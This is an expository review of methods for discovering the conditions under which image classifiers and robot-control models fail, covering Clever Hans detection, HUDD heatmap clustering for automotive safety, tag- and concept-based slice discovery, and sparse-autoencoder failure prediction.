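Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), after finding a fault by hand. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare a neural network with an older type of image classifier on PASCAL VOC, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

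Spectral relevance analysis automates the search for such cases. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, then groups the heatmaps by spectral clustering. This method links similar heatmaps and uses the eigenvalues of a matrix of those links to find groups with few links between them. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated, so an analyst can tell which classes deserve attention before looking at any images.

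The analysis sorted the older classifier's horse images into four groups. The relevance fell on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones. The images with the tag probably split into two groups because the comparison depends on where in the picture the relevance falls.

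The method also revealed a fault in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other shapes, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted this padding. Changing the padding changed the network's output considerably.

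As in the wolf and snow example, each group shows a cue that the model used but not when the model fails. The method clusters all the images of a class, including those the model classified correctly, so an analyst still has to measure the error rate on images where the cue misleads, such as horses without a tag or cars with one.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2024) extended relevance propagation to models trained without labels, but did not extend the clustering. One of these models, PubMedCLIP, turns medical images into features that other classifiers can use. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over positive and negative X-rays. To see why PubMedCLIP treated two scans as similar, Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity score back to pairs of regions, one in each scan. For the COVID-positive scans they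 show, the similarity came from text printed on both images.

All the positive scans came from one collection, while the negative scans came from that collection and a second one. The classifier raised false alarms on 10 of the 25 negatives (40%) from the first collection and on none of the 45 from the second. Anyone who knew where the scans came from could have found this pattern by counting. The attribution added a likely reason for it, without using information about the source.

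Their other case concerns a factory inspection model that flags products unlike the defect-free examples it has seen. Attribution showed that part of the model's score came from very fine detail, much of it in the irrelevant background, which suggested that the model would miss more defects in smoother images. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a resizing method that smooths the image, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every image before it reached the model restored nearly all of its performance. Attribution had led them to a failure condition that no image in the original test set met.

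### Why car makers need a list of unsafe conditions

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) clustered only the images that a model gets wrong. They developed their method, HUDD, with IEE, a car sensor supplier whose products have to comply with two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, while ISO/PAS 21448 deals with hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. According to Fahmy and colleagues, the standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe and to design countermeasures.

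Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) explain in *HUDD* that a high accuracy score is not enough under ISO/PAS 21448, because engineers may set a target for accuracy but remain liable for hazardous situations that are rare in the test set. In their example, drivers often turn their heads on the road, but a simulator that draws the head's angle evenly between 160 and 220 degrees produces few faces turned all the way to one side, where one eye is barely visible. A gaze detector could fail on nearly all of those faces and still have a high average accuracy.

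Naming the condition also helps engineers choose a countermeasure. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a system that checks whether a car seat is occupied. If one cluster of its failures shows child seats holding a bag, engineers can add such pictures to the training data or, if that doesn't work, add a radar sensor. They can also judge how much the failure matters. Mistaking a bag for a child causes a false alarm, whereas a system that misreads the driver's gaze may fail to detect that the driver isn't watching the road.

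### How HUDD forms its clusters

HUDD starts from the idea that failures with the same cause should have similar heatmaps. It computes these heatmaps with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that ignores negative connections. In a fully connected layer, unit i receives the relevance

Rᵢ = Σₗ [ zᵢₗ / (z₁ₗ + z₂ₗ + …) ] × Rₗ, where zᵢₗ = aᵢ × max(wᵢₗ, 0).

Here l runs over the units in the next layer, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢₗ is the weight of its connection to unit l. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2, 1 and −1 from three units below it. HUDD's rule ignores the −1 and passes back 4, 2 and 0, whereas the basic rule would pass back 6, 3 and −3.

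The calculation scores every unit in every layer, so each failed image has a heatmap for each internal layer as well as one for its pixels. Fahmy and colleagues use the internal layers because these leave out details such as the background. They based most of their networks on AlexNet, an early image classifier, whose eighth layer has a heatmap with 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries.

For each layer, HUDD rescales the entries so that the lowest value in any heatmap becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The distance between two failed images a and b is then the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps:

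distance(a, b) = √ Σ (Hₐ − H_b)²,

where the sum runs over all the entries. Hierarchical clustering starts with every image in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To decide where to stop, HUDD gives each possible grouping a score:

score = (1/k) × Σⱼ (share of the failed images in cluster j) × (average distance between pairs in cluster j),

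where k is the number of clusters. It stops adding clusters at the point where more of them would hardly lower the score. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest score, which should have the most tightly grouped clusters.

This way of choosing a layer has two biases. The shares already add up to 1, so also dividing by k favours layers with more clusters. Euclidean distance also grows with the number of entries. AlexNet's tenth layer has only 4,096 entries, so if the typical difference per entry were the same, its distances would be about a third of those in the eighth layer. The chosen layer may therefore be one of the smaller ones, whether or not it separates the causes best.

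An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they share. The gaze detector sorts pictures of eyes into eight directions. In two of its clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in two others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. In another, the eye looked straight ahead, for which the detector has no category. That cluster included several wrong answers, such as "top left" and "top centre". "Top centre" errors also appeared in a boundary cluster, so a plain table of wrong answers would have mixed up these causes. The engineer can also use the names to choose a repair. More training images may help near a boundary, but an eye looking straight ahead needs a ninth category.

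### Checking the causes

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images: the gaze detector, a drowsiness detector that decides whether an eye is open, a head-pose classifier and a network that locates 27 points on a face. The other two used real photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and one to recognise eyeglasses. HUDD produced between 14 and 20 clusters for five of the networks and 71 for the face-point network, where it clustered the errors for each part of the face separately. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster would see between 1.5% and 22.8% of the failed images.

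The simulators record settings such as the angle of the head, which allowed a check that did not depend on anyone's impression of the pictures. For each cluster and setting, Fahmy and colleagues computed

reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster / variance among all failed images).

If a cluster contains only heads turned to the left, the angle varies little within it and the reduction is close to 100%. All the clusters for gaze and head pose had at least one setting with a reduction of 50% or more, as did 96% of those for face points and 57% of those for drowsiness.

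They then checked whether the shared setting was a plausible cause. They listed values at which they expected failures, such as the boundaries between gaze directions, and required a cluster's average to be close to one of them. 13 of 15 clusters met this requirement for gaze (the total is given as 16 elsewhere in the paper), 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for drowsiness. Head pose was among the causes identified for the drowsiness detector but not for the gaze detector, so the turned head remains a hypothetical example for gaze.

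The closeness requirement was loose. Each gaze direction covers 45 degrees, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a boundary counted as close, so half of possible averages would pass. The clusters that failed the check were also informative. Two head-pose clusters shared visible white teeth, which no training image showed, and some drowsiness clusters showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes. No simulator setting described either feature, and people found them by looking at the clusters.

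Both checks compare failed images only with other failed images, so they don't show how often the network fails on images that share a feature. If the network is correct on most faces with visible teeth, "visible teeth" is a poor failure condition even if every image in the cluster shows them.

### Retraining with the clusters

HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new training images. It selects the unlabelled images whose heatmaps are closest to those of the failed images in each cluster, and people label only these. It then duplicates images until every cluster has the same number, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two alternatives in which people labelled the same number of images, chosen at random. One retrained the network on all of these images, and the other only on those the network had got wrong. The table shows accuracy on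 the test set, with the better of the two alternatives in the fourth column.

| Network | Before | After HUDD | After best alternative | HUDD's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Face points | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |
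| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |

The largest gain was 30.24 percentage points, for face points, but adding images chosen without clustering gave a gain of 28.84 points on the same network. Most of the improvement came from having more images. For face points and head pose, the new images showed two simulated faces that were not among the six in the original training set. Choosing images by cluster added about one point on average. That figure may be slightly inflated, because HUDD picked images that resembled the failures in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measured accuracy on the same test set.

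### A comparison of 99 pipelines

The same group later asked whether heatmaps were the best basis for clustering. They had already built an alternative, SAFE, which uses the inspected model only to identify which images failed. It passes those images through VGG-16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and clusters the features that VGG-16 computes.

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 combinations of features, compression and clustering methods. The features came from heatmaps of the pixels, heatmaps of the layer that HUDD selects, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild images), or one of four pretrained classifiers, with and without further training on the task. They left out HUDD's original hierarchical clustering because it had done poorly in a preliminary test.

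To know the true causes of failure, the researchers took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed. The alterations, which served as the known causes, included blur, darkness, a mask over the mouth and an unfamiliar object on a car seat. Six networks for use in cars gave 29 combinations of network and cause. The researchers then mixed the altered images with ordinary failures and scored the clusters on purity and coverage. A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that have the same known cause. A cause is covered if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. Error coverage is a different measure, which counts errors rather than causes.

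The best combinations used a pretrained classifier without further training, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN. UMAP reduces each image's features to two numbers while keeping similar images close together. DBSCAN treats dense regions of this map as clusters and leaves out isolated points, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. All the pipelines in this table used both methods, and the figures are averages over the six networks.

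| Features | Purity | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% |
| Heatmaps of HUDD's chosen layer | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Heatmaps of the pixels | 60.4% | 65.0% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 pipeline, partly because it works better on rare causes. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, this pipeline covered it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for more common causes. No pipeline did well on causes below 5%, which is a serious weakness when the analysis is meant to find rare hazards. The VGG-16 pipeline also produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, so an engineer would see each cause about six times on average.

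Pretrained features do better than heatmaps in both sets of results in the paper, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A summary covering only the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks reports 99% purity and 96% coverage for the best heatmap pipeline, while the detailed results for those three networks average about 66% purity and 75% coverage. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its discussion fits the lower figures.

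### If similar pictures group better than similar heatmaps

Attaoui and colleagues attribute the heatmaps' low scores to the kind of fault they planted. A heatmap highlights parts of an image, but blur affects every part. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, their heatmaps may differ, which would put the images in different clusters. Four of the alterations (noise, blur, darkness and rescaling) change the whole image, and all four were used with each of the six networks. They account for 24 of the 29 planted causes, so the test strongly favours methods that detect changes in an image's overall look.

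Further training on the task made the pretrained features much worse. The purity of the best VGG-16 pipeline fell from 94.3% to 40.4%. The training images had none of the planted faults, and Attaoui and colleagues suggest that the retrained features grouped images by properties that mattered for the original task. The inspected model's heatmaps may have a similar limitation, because its training didn't require it to tell blurred images from dark ones.

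The results were closer on failures that nobody had planted. For the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, Attaoui and colleagues used simulator settings to define the likely causes, such as a gaze near a boundary. The pipeline that combined HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the purest clusters of the 99 pipelines. Its purity was 92%, compared with 87% for the VGG-16 pipeline, but it covered 91% of the causes, compared with 100%. Heatmaps therefore seem more competitive when the cause is a detail that matters to the task.

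The comparison scores a method by how well it recovers the alteration that the experimenters made. Blurred images may fail for several different reasons inside the network, and a method that separated them by reason would score lower, so the comparison doesn't show that heatmaps are unfaithful. But the results do count against HUDD's starting assumption, because images that fail from the same external cause often have different heatmaps. For an engineer who needs a list of unsafe conditions, a single group of blurred images is more useful than five groups with different shadows.

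Image similarity has the opposite weakness. It uses only the failed images, so it can group them by something unrelated to the failure. The seat images in this study came from ten different cars, so the failures could form a cluster for each car even if the network failed equally often in all ten. A cluster containing only failures from car 4 would then not help describe when the network fails. Comparing error rates across the cars would show this.

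### From clusters to explicit expressions

In both HUDD and SAFE, a person has to put into words what the images in a cluster have in common. SEDE, another method from the same research group, replaces that step with a search in a simulator. According to Attaoui and colleagues, SEDE first applies HUDD to real-world photographs on which the model failed. For each cluster, an evolutionary algorithm then repeatedly varies the simulator's settings, keeping those that produce images similar to the ones in the cluster. Finally, a rule-learning program called PART turns these images' settings into expressions that describe the cluster, such as "head angle above 210 degrees and eye opening below 25 pixels" (a made-up example).

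An expression like this is more precise than "turned head". Engineers can test it by generating thousands of new images that satisfy it, including ones the network handles correctly, and measuring the error rate. They can also change the head angle while keeping the face and lighting fixed, which is hard to do with a photograph.

The expressions can only use the simulator's settings. The simulator had no setting for the white teeth or almond-shaped eyes in HUDD's clusters, so SEDE could at best describe them through other settings that correlated with them. The model may also fail on a simulated face for a different reason than on the photograph it resembles. An engineer would therefore still need to test the expression on real photographs.

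## Conditions built from concepts and sparse features

HUDD doesn't name its clusters, and two people looking at the same images might name them differently. Vision-language models such as CLIP can automate the naming. They turn images and text into embeddings (lists of numbers) in one shared space, where an image lies close to text that fits it. A program can then name a cluster of failures by finding the text closest to it. Alternatively, it can first label every image with attributes and then measure the error rate for each combination of attributes.

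### Clusters first or words first

Domino, a method from 2022, starts with clusters. According to *CB-SLICE*, which uses Domino for comparison, it groups images that lie close together in CLIP's space and on which the model makes similar mistakes. It then gives each candidate sentence a score:

score(sentence) = e(sentence) · [ average e(images in the cluster) − average e(images of the class) ].

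Here e is CLIP's embedding, and the product is large when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a cluster of misclassified ape images, subtracting the average ape embedding removes what most ape images share. "A photo of an ape" then scores low, and a sentence about branches scores high if the cluster shows more branches than usual. But some sentence always has the highest score, so Domino returns a description even when the images have little in common.

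*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) starts with a pretrained tagging model, which lists what it recognises in each image, such as "grass", "orange" or "zoo". For each class, PRIME drops the rare tags and tries every combination of up to four of the others. It reports a combination if enough images have all of its tags, accuracy on those images is far enough below the class average, and every tag is needed. A tag is needed if removing it from the combination raises accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for combinations of two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four.

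On Living17, a collection of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, this search took under five minutes and found 132 conditions. Each covered at least 30 images and lowered accuracy by at least 30 points. In one of them, accuracy on apes fell from 86.2% to 41.9% when the tags "black", "hang" and "branch" all appeared. Rezaei and colleagues then checked the same tags on images that the search had not used:

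| Tags in the picture | Accuracy on new ape images |
|---|---|
| Black | 73.2% |
| Hang | 70.1% |
| Branch | 69.2% |
| Hang, branch | 56.3% |
| Hang, black | 56.3% |
| Branch, black | 54.7% |
| Hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

This check matters because about 100 tags per class give some four million combinations of up to four tags. The search keeps a triple only if it is harder than each of its pairs, so the pattern in the table had to appear in the images searched, but not necessarily in new ones.

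### Which order describes failures better

To compare descriptions, Rezaei and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each one matched the images in its group. They measured the average score, how much the scores varied within the group, and how well the scores separated those images from others of the same class. PRIME did better than Domino on all three measures, even though Domino picks its sentences by how well they align with the images in CLIP's embedding space.

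They also examined why clusters are hard to describe, using CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "blond hair". Faces that share many attributes are not always close together in CLIP's embedding space. Pairs that shared at least five attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time, and this fell to 25% for pairs that shared at least seven. A cluster in this space will therefore tend to leave out some faces that fit a description and include others that don't.

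This supports the claim that PRIME's descriptions fit their images better, but PRIME has a built-in advantage. It forms each group from images that have the tags, so the tags fit the group unless the tagging model makes mistakes. The comparison also leaves out error coverage, which Rezaei and colleagues say depends on the dataset and the settings. Domino could find a large group of errors that no combination of tags describes, and this would not raise its score on these measures.

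Tags also apply to the whole picture, so if a picture of an ape is tagged "black, hang, branch", the black object may not be the ape. Rezaei and colleagues found that accuracy on foxes fell from 82.0% to 35.3% when the tags indicated a zoo and a white object. The white object might be the fox or something behind it. When they report conditions, they avoid using a language model to turn tags into sentences, because it might attach an adjective to the wrong object.

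### Conditions on single objects

An object detector has to find every object in a picture, and a description of the whole picture may not explain why the detector missed one. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" fit a picture whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person. *GH-ESD* therefore tests phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" on one object at a time.

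Some of the phrases come from a language model, which lists reasons why the task might be difficult. Others come from captions of regions in the test images. A vision-language model then answers whether each phrase fits each object, and GH-ESD turns its raw outputs for "yes" and "no" into a score:

c = exp(yes) / [exp(yes) + exp(no)].

Outputs of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a score of 0.88. Conventional methods compare a subgroup's error rate with a fixed threshold, but GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected very distant cars, for which the trend was inconsistent.

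GH-ESD's trend test sorts the objects by score, fits a line within each of many overlapping windows and keeps the steepest slope. A window can contain as few as five objects, so the steepest slope will often be positive by chance, which makes the test less strict than it sounds. The paper also tries a rank correlation version with a significance test, which performs about as well and seems less likely to mistake chance for a trend.

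For the evaluation, three researchers used more than 12,000 images to define 21 error slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking which errors belonged to each slice. The main measure, Precision@10, is calculated by matching each known slice to the most similar discovered slice and taking the share of the discovered slice's top ten examples that belong to the known one. On detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2, which uses combinations of tags, scored 0.63.

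The difference in list length matters more to an engineer. GH-ESD produced 102 phrases, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations. A language model judged 74% of the phrases and 36% of the combinations to be related to a known slice. The phrases covered 90% of the known slices, compared with 71% for the combinations.

The benchmark is easier than a real test set because its makers replaced every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer, leaving no unrelated errors to mislead the search. Phrases from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, compared with 0.21 for phrases from the images. GH-ESD therefore depends mostly on difficulties covered by the language model's general knowledge, and would be less likely to find an oddity such as the blue padding on aeroplane pictures.

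The phrases from *GH-ESD* seem useful for repairs. Further training on all bicycle pictures raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. When *GH-ESD* gave extra weight to pictures that fitted "bicycle partially occluded by a person", the average precision rose to 33.6. Giving extra weight to any difficult pictures might produce some of this gain, but the paper doesn't test this.

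### A model that works through named concepts

PRIME and GH-ESD get their words from outside models, so the model under inspection may not use the attributes they name. A concept bottleneck model is designed to avoid this. Its first part, the concept encoder, predicts named concepts such as "black bill" or "lake". Its second part, the label predictor, predicts the label from those concepts alone. Changing a concept before it reaches the label predictor is called an intervention, and its effect on the label is easy to measure.

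*CB-SLICE* uses such interventions to select the concepts involved in errors. For each misclassified image and each concept, it computes

T = (1 − p) × KL(label with concept absent ‖ original label) + p × KL(label with concept present ‖ original label),

where p is the model's probability that the concept is present. Each "label" here is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set is from another. It is zero when they are identical.

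The formula is simpler in these experiments because the label predictor receives every concept rounded to present or absent. Setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing, so one of the formula's two terms is always zero. T is then the probability the model gives to the opposite value, multiplied by the effect of switching to that value.

Suppose a model calls a landbird a waterbird with 80% probability, and switching "medium size" from present to absent lowers this to 30%. The effect is

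0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58.

If the model was 60% sure that the bird was medium-sized, T is 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23. If it was 99% sure, T is only 0.006, although switching the concept corrects the label in both cases. The score therefore tends to miss concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence. The datasets include the correct value of each concept, so a more direct test would insert that value and check whether the label becomes correct.

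After selecting up to ten concepts per class, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by the model's raw scores for those concepts. It favours clusters whose members share both true and predicted concepts. To describe a cluster, it repeats the intervention and lists the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it. These concepts explain why the images are grouped together, but may not explain why the model misclassified them.

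### Results on known failures

*CB-SLICE* tests the method on four datasets in which certain groups are known to cause errors. In Waterbirds, for example, most pictures show landbirds against land and waterbirds against water, and models often fail on the exceptions. The table gives Precision@10 for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together.

| Dataset and task | Known failing groups | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
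|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird or waterbird | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA: male or female | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift: cat or dog | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| MNIST-Sum: sum of two digits | 1 + 1 not in red, 2 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Some of this lead comes from the set-up. CB-SLICE clusters only the misclassified images, while the other methods also process correctly classified ones. In Waterbirds, the two known groups make up 5% of the validation images but, judging by the reported accuracies, about half of the roughly 95 errors. CB-SLICE divided these errors into ten clusters of about ten images each, and even a random division would produce some clusters with several members of a known group. A random division would not reach 0.83, but the difference in set-up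 makes the comparison with Domino uneven.

Results for the same method also vary widely between papers. *GH-ESD* reports a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, whereas *CB-SLICE* reports between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model. One likely reason is that CB-SLICE's validation set has very few of the exceptions, including only 44 waterbirds on land.

The concept lists also include the attributes that define most of the failing groups, such as "lake", "blond hair" and "red". These datasets therefore do not show how well the method works when the relevant concept is missing from the list. The paper acknowledges that the method may work less well in that case.

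### Errors that do not start with a concept

The argument for CB-SLICE is that in a bottleneck model, "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". But errors can also come from the label predictor, which on MNIST-Sum sometimes gives the wrong label even when the concepts are right.

In this task, the model is given a picture of two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 and has to predict their sum. The experimenters coloured red 225 of the 250 training pictures of 1 + 1 and included only 25 pictures of 2 + 2. Both versions of the bottleneck model then got every picture of 2 + 2 wrong, and every picture of 1 + 1 that wasn't red. In the clusters shown for these two failures, the model predicted the concepts for both digits correctly but got the sum wrong, giving 5 for 2 + 2.

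The label predictor is a single linear layer, which is capable of adding digits. If a and b are the digits, it can give each possible answer y the score

2ya + 2yb − y²,

which is highest when y = a + b. For 2 + 2, the answers 3, 4 and 5 score 15, 16 and 15. The likely cause is therefore the training data. With so few examples of 2 + 2, the layer did not learn suitable weights for that combination, and it probably learned to use red as a sign that the answer was 2.

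An error can therefore come from either part of the model, and each needs a different repair. In another cluster, the concept encoder read a 3 as a 2, so the model gave 3 + 3 as 5. More varied pictures of the digit 3 might fix this, but the failure on 2 + 2 calls for more pictures of that pair. *CB-SLICE* distinguishes the two kinds of error in its discussion of the clusters by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones. That comparison is more useful than the original premise, although it needs correct concept labels for the failed images.

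The Waterbirds results show how concepts can refine a condition. The models classify about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so water alone does not account for the failures. In one cluster of misclassified landbirds, the model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the images with that concept are of waterbirds. But the condition "landbirds that the model predicts are medium-sized" only partly describes the pictures, so someone choosing what to photograph would still need to know what makes the model predict "medium size" for a small bird.

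A bottleneck model can also fail differently from the model a company wants to use. An ordinary network recognised 75.0% of the waterbirds on land, while the two bottleneck versions recognised 47.7% and 63.6%. On 1 + 1 without red, the ordinary network got 35.7% right and the bottleneck models got none. If engineers train a bottleneck model only to analyse an ordinary one, they face the same problem as with Barlow's second network.

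### Sparse features that predict CLIP's errors

Sparse autoencoders can supply features from a model's own activations without a list of concepts. The encoder turns an activation vector z into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those values to rebuild z. In a common version, training minimises

‖rebuilt z − z‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values),

where no feature value can be negative. The first term preserves information and the second keeps most features inactive. Researchers hope that each feature will then have one meaning.

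*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses sparse features to predict when CLIP will misclassify an image. The method averages each of its autoencoder's 49,152 features over all parts of the image. A small network then receives the 300 largest values and predicts whether CLIP is right or wrong. The errors include ordinary mistakes and those caused by blurring, other image corruption, or deliberate attacks.

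Training has three stages. The researchers first train the autoencoder to rebuild CLIP's activations, then keep it fixed while they train the error predictor, and finally train both together. On ImageNet, the finished system had an AUROC of 81.4%, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier method they tested. Leaving out parts of the procedure gave lower scores:

| Input to the error predictor | AUROC on ImageNet |
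|---|---|
| CLIP's activations, without an autoencoder | 64.6% |
| Autoencoder features, not retrained on errors | 70.2% |
| Retrained features, without training the predictor first | 77.4% |
| Full procedure | 81.4% |

Features that the autoencoder learned only from CLIP's activations account for 5.6 points of the improvement over raw activations. Retraining them to predict errors adds another 11.2 points, although some of that gain may come from the extra labelled images used in the last stage.

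### Whether retrained features still describe CLIP

CLIP does not change during this training, so any information in a retrained feature was already in CLIP's activations. Ma and colleagues also report that the autoencoder still rebuilds those activations well, although its average squared error rose by about a quarter, from 0.0015 to 0.0019. In this limited sense, the features still describe the original model.

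It is less clear whether CLIP uses them. A feature could detect image noise, which makes errors more likely, without CLIP relying on that feature to choose a label. One could test this by feeding the rebuilt activations back into CLIP and measuring how often its answers change, first with all the features and then with individual ones removed. Ma and colleagues give one example, in which removing features linked to "automobile" corrected CLIP's answer for a truck from "automobile" to "truck", but a single example doesn't show how often this works.

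Retraining also changed what the features respond to. For each feature, the researchers took the ten images that activated it most and measured how mixed their classes were. The average entropy fell from 2.60 to 1.96 bits, roughly like going from six equally common classes to four. People examined the 5% of features with the highest average activation and found a consistent class-related meaning in 25.5% of them, up from 18.6% before retraining.

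Ma and colleagues explain CLIP's errors mainly as a loss of class-specific concepts. Among the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified images, 703 were specific to a class, compared with 586 of the 1,000 most often active on ordinary mistakes. The rest responded to several classes or to image style. But the researchers had retrained the features to separate correct answers from errors, so some difference of this kind is unsurprising. Repeating the analysis with the original autoencoder would show how much of the difference depends on the retraining.

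Even if the pattern holds, a person can't recognise the failure condition "fewer class-specific features are active" by looking at a photograph. The system can warn a user not to trust a particular answer, but an engineer would still need to find out which kinds of pictures trigger the warning.

### Sparse features in a robot that fails

A robot's failures unfold over time, so it may be possible to see what happened just before them. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They ran it in a simulator 50 times on each of ten tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs.

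Their autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps 64 at each step. A simple classifier predicted whether a run would fail from the average of these features over the last 40 steps. On 95 runs held out from the classifier's training, its AUROC was 0.81, versus 0.80 for the same method with raw activations. The sparse features therefore preserved the information about failure but did not clearly improve the prediction.

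To see whether a warning would come early enough, the researchers restarted failed runs from various points. Before the point at which the restarted runs almost always failed, the sparse features still predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.71. A threshold that caught 88% of failures before that point also raised false alarms in 64% of successful runs. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

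The researchers then looked for individual features associated with failure. For each feature, they ranked the runs by its highest 40-step average and examined the top 30. For feature 480, 29 of those 30 runs failed. In these runs, the feature rose sharply and stayed high while the arm remained almost still near the object it was meant to move.

Features 850, 35 and 467 also had 29 failures in their top 30 runs, but all of those runs came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA failed at this task 88% of the time, so 30 random runs of the task would include about 26 failures on average, and about one such selection in 30 would include at least 29. Among 2,048 features, some could reach 29 by chance, or simply because they respond to moka pots.

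The evidence for feature 480 is stronger because its top runs came from four tasks. In Rogers and colleagues' ranking, however, failed runs have more opportunities to reach a high value because they continue to the time limit, while successful runs end early. A feature that responds to a motionless arm would also become active because the robot was already stuck. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat these features as markers of failure, not causes.

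### Testing the descriptions

To name each feature, the researchers took a clip from each run at the moment when the feature rose most clearly. A vision-language model wrote a description based on three of these clips and one successful run. Another model, given only the description, then predicted which held-out clips activated the feature. The average AUROC across 12 feature–task pairs was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers swapped in descriptions of other features.

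The individual results varied widely:

| Feature and task | Description, shortened | AUROC | With another feature's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1671, cans in basket | Carrying a grasped can and placing it in the basket | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 132, book in caddy | Placing the book in the back compartment | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 480, stove and one pot | Moving towards the pot without holding it | 0.72 | 0.46 |
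| 480, two pots | Stalled attempt to grasp the pot | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 850, two pots | Open gripper approaching the middle pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The description of feature 850 predicted the feature's activity worse than guessing, and a description of another feature predicted it far better. Each score is uncertain by about 0.2 because there were only 24 clips per pair, but this gap is probably too large to be explained by that uncertainty. The description of feature 132 scored very well, but so did the description of another feature substituted for it, probably because several features on that task respond to similar movements.

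The results for feature 480 matter most for describing failure. The description "stalled attempt to grasp the pot" barely helped to predict the feature on the task with two pots, although it sounds like a useful failure condition and matches what the researchers saw in the videos. On a third task, the feature's description was of a mug near an open microwave, with no mention of stalling. Rogers and colleagues reasonably treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

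### How a feature's name can be wrong

The examples used to name a feature don't show whether it also activates on similar examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this with features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for ten similar ones. They call the share of new texts that activate the feature its sensitivity.

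Of 1,347 features that had scored highly for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To rule out bad writing as the cause, people compared some of the texts that failed to activate a feature with that feature's original examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, nearly the same as the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

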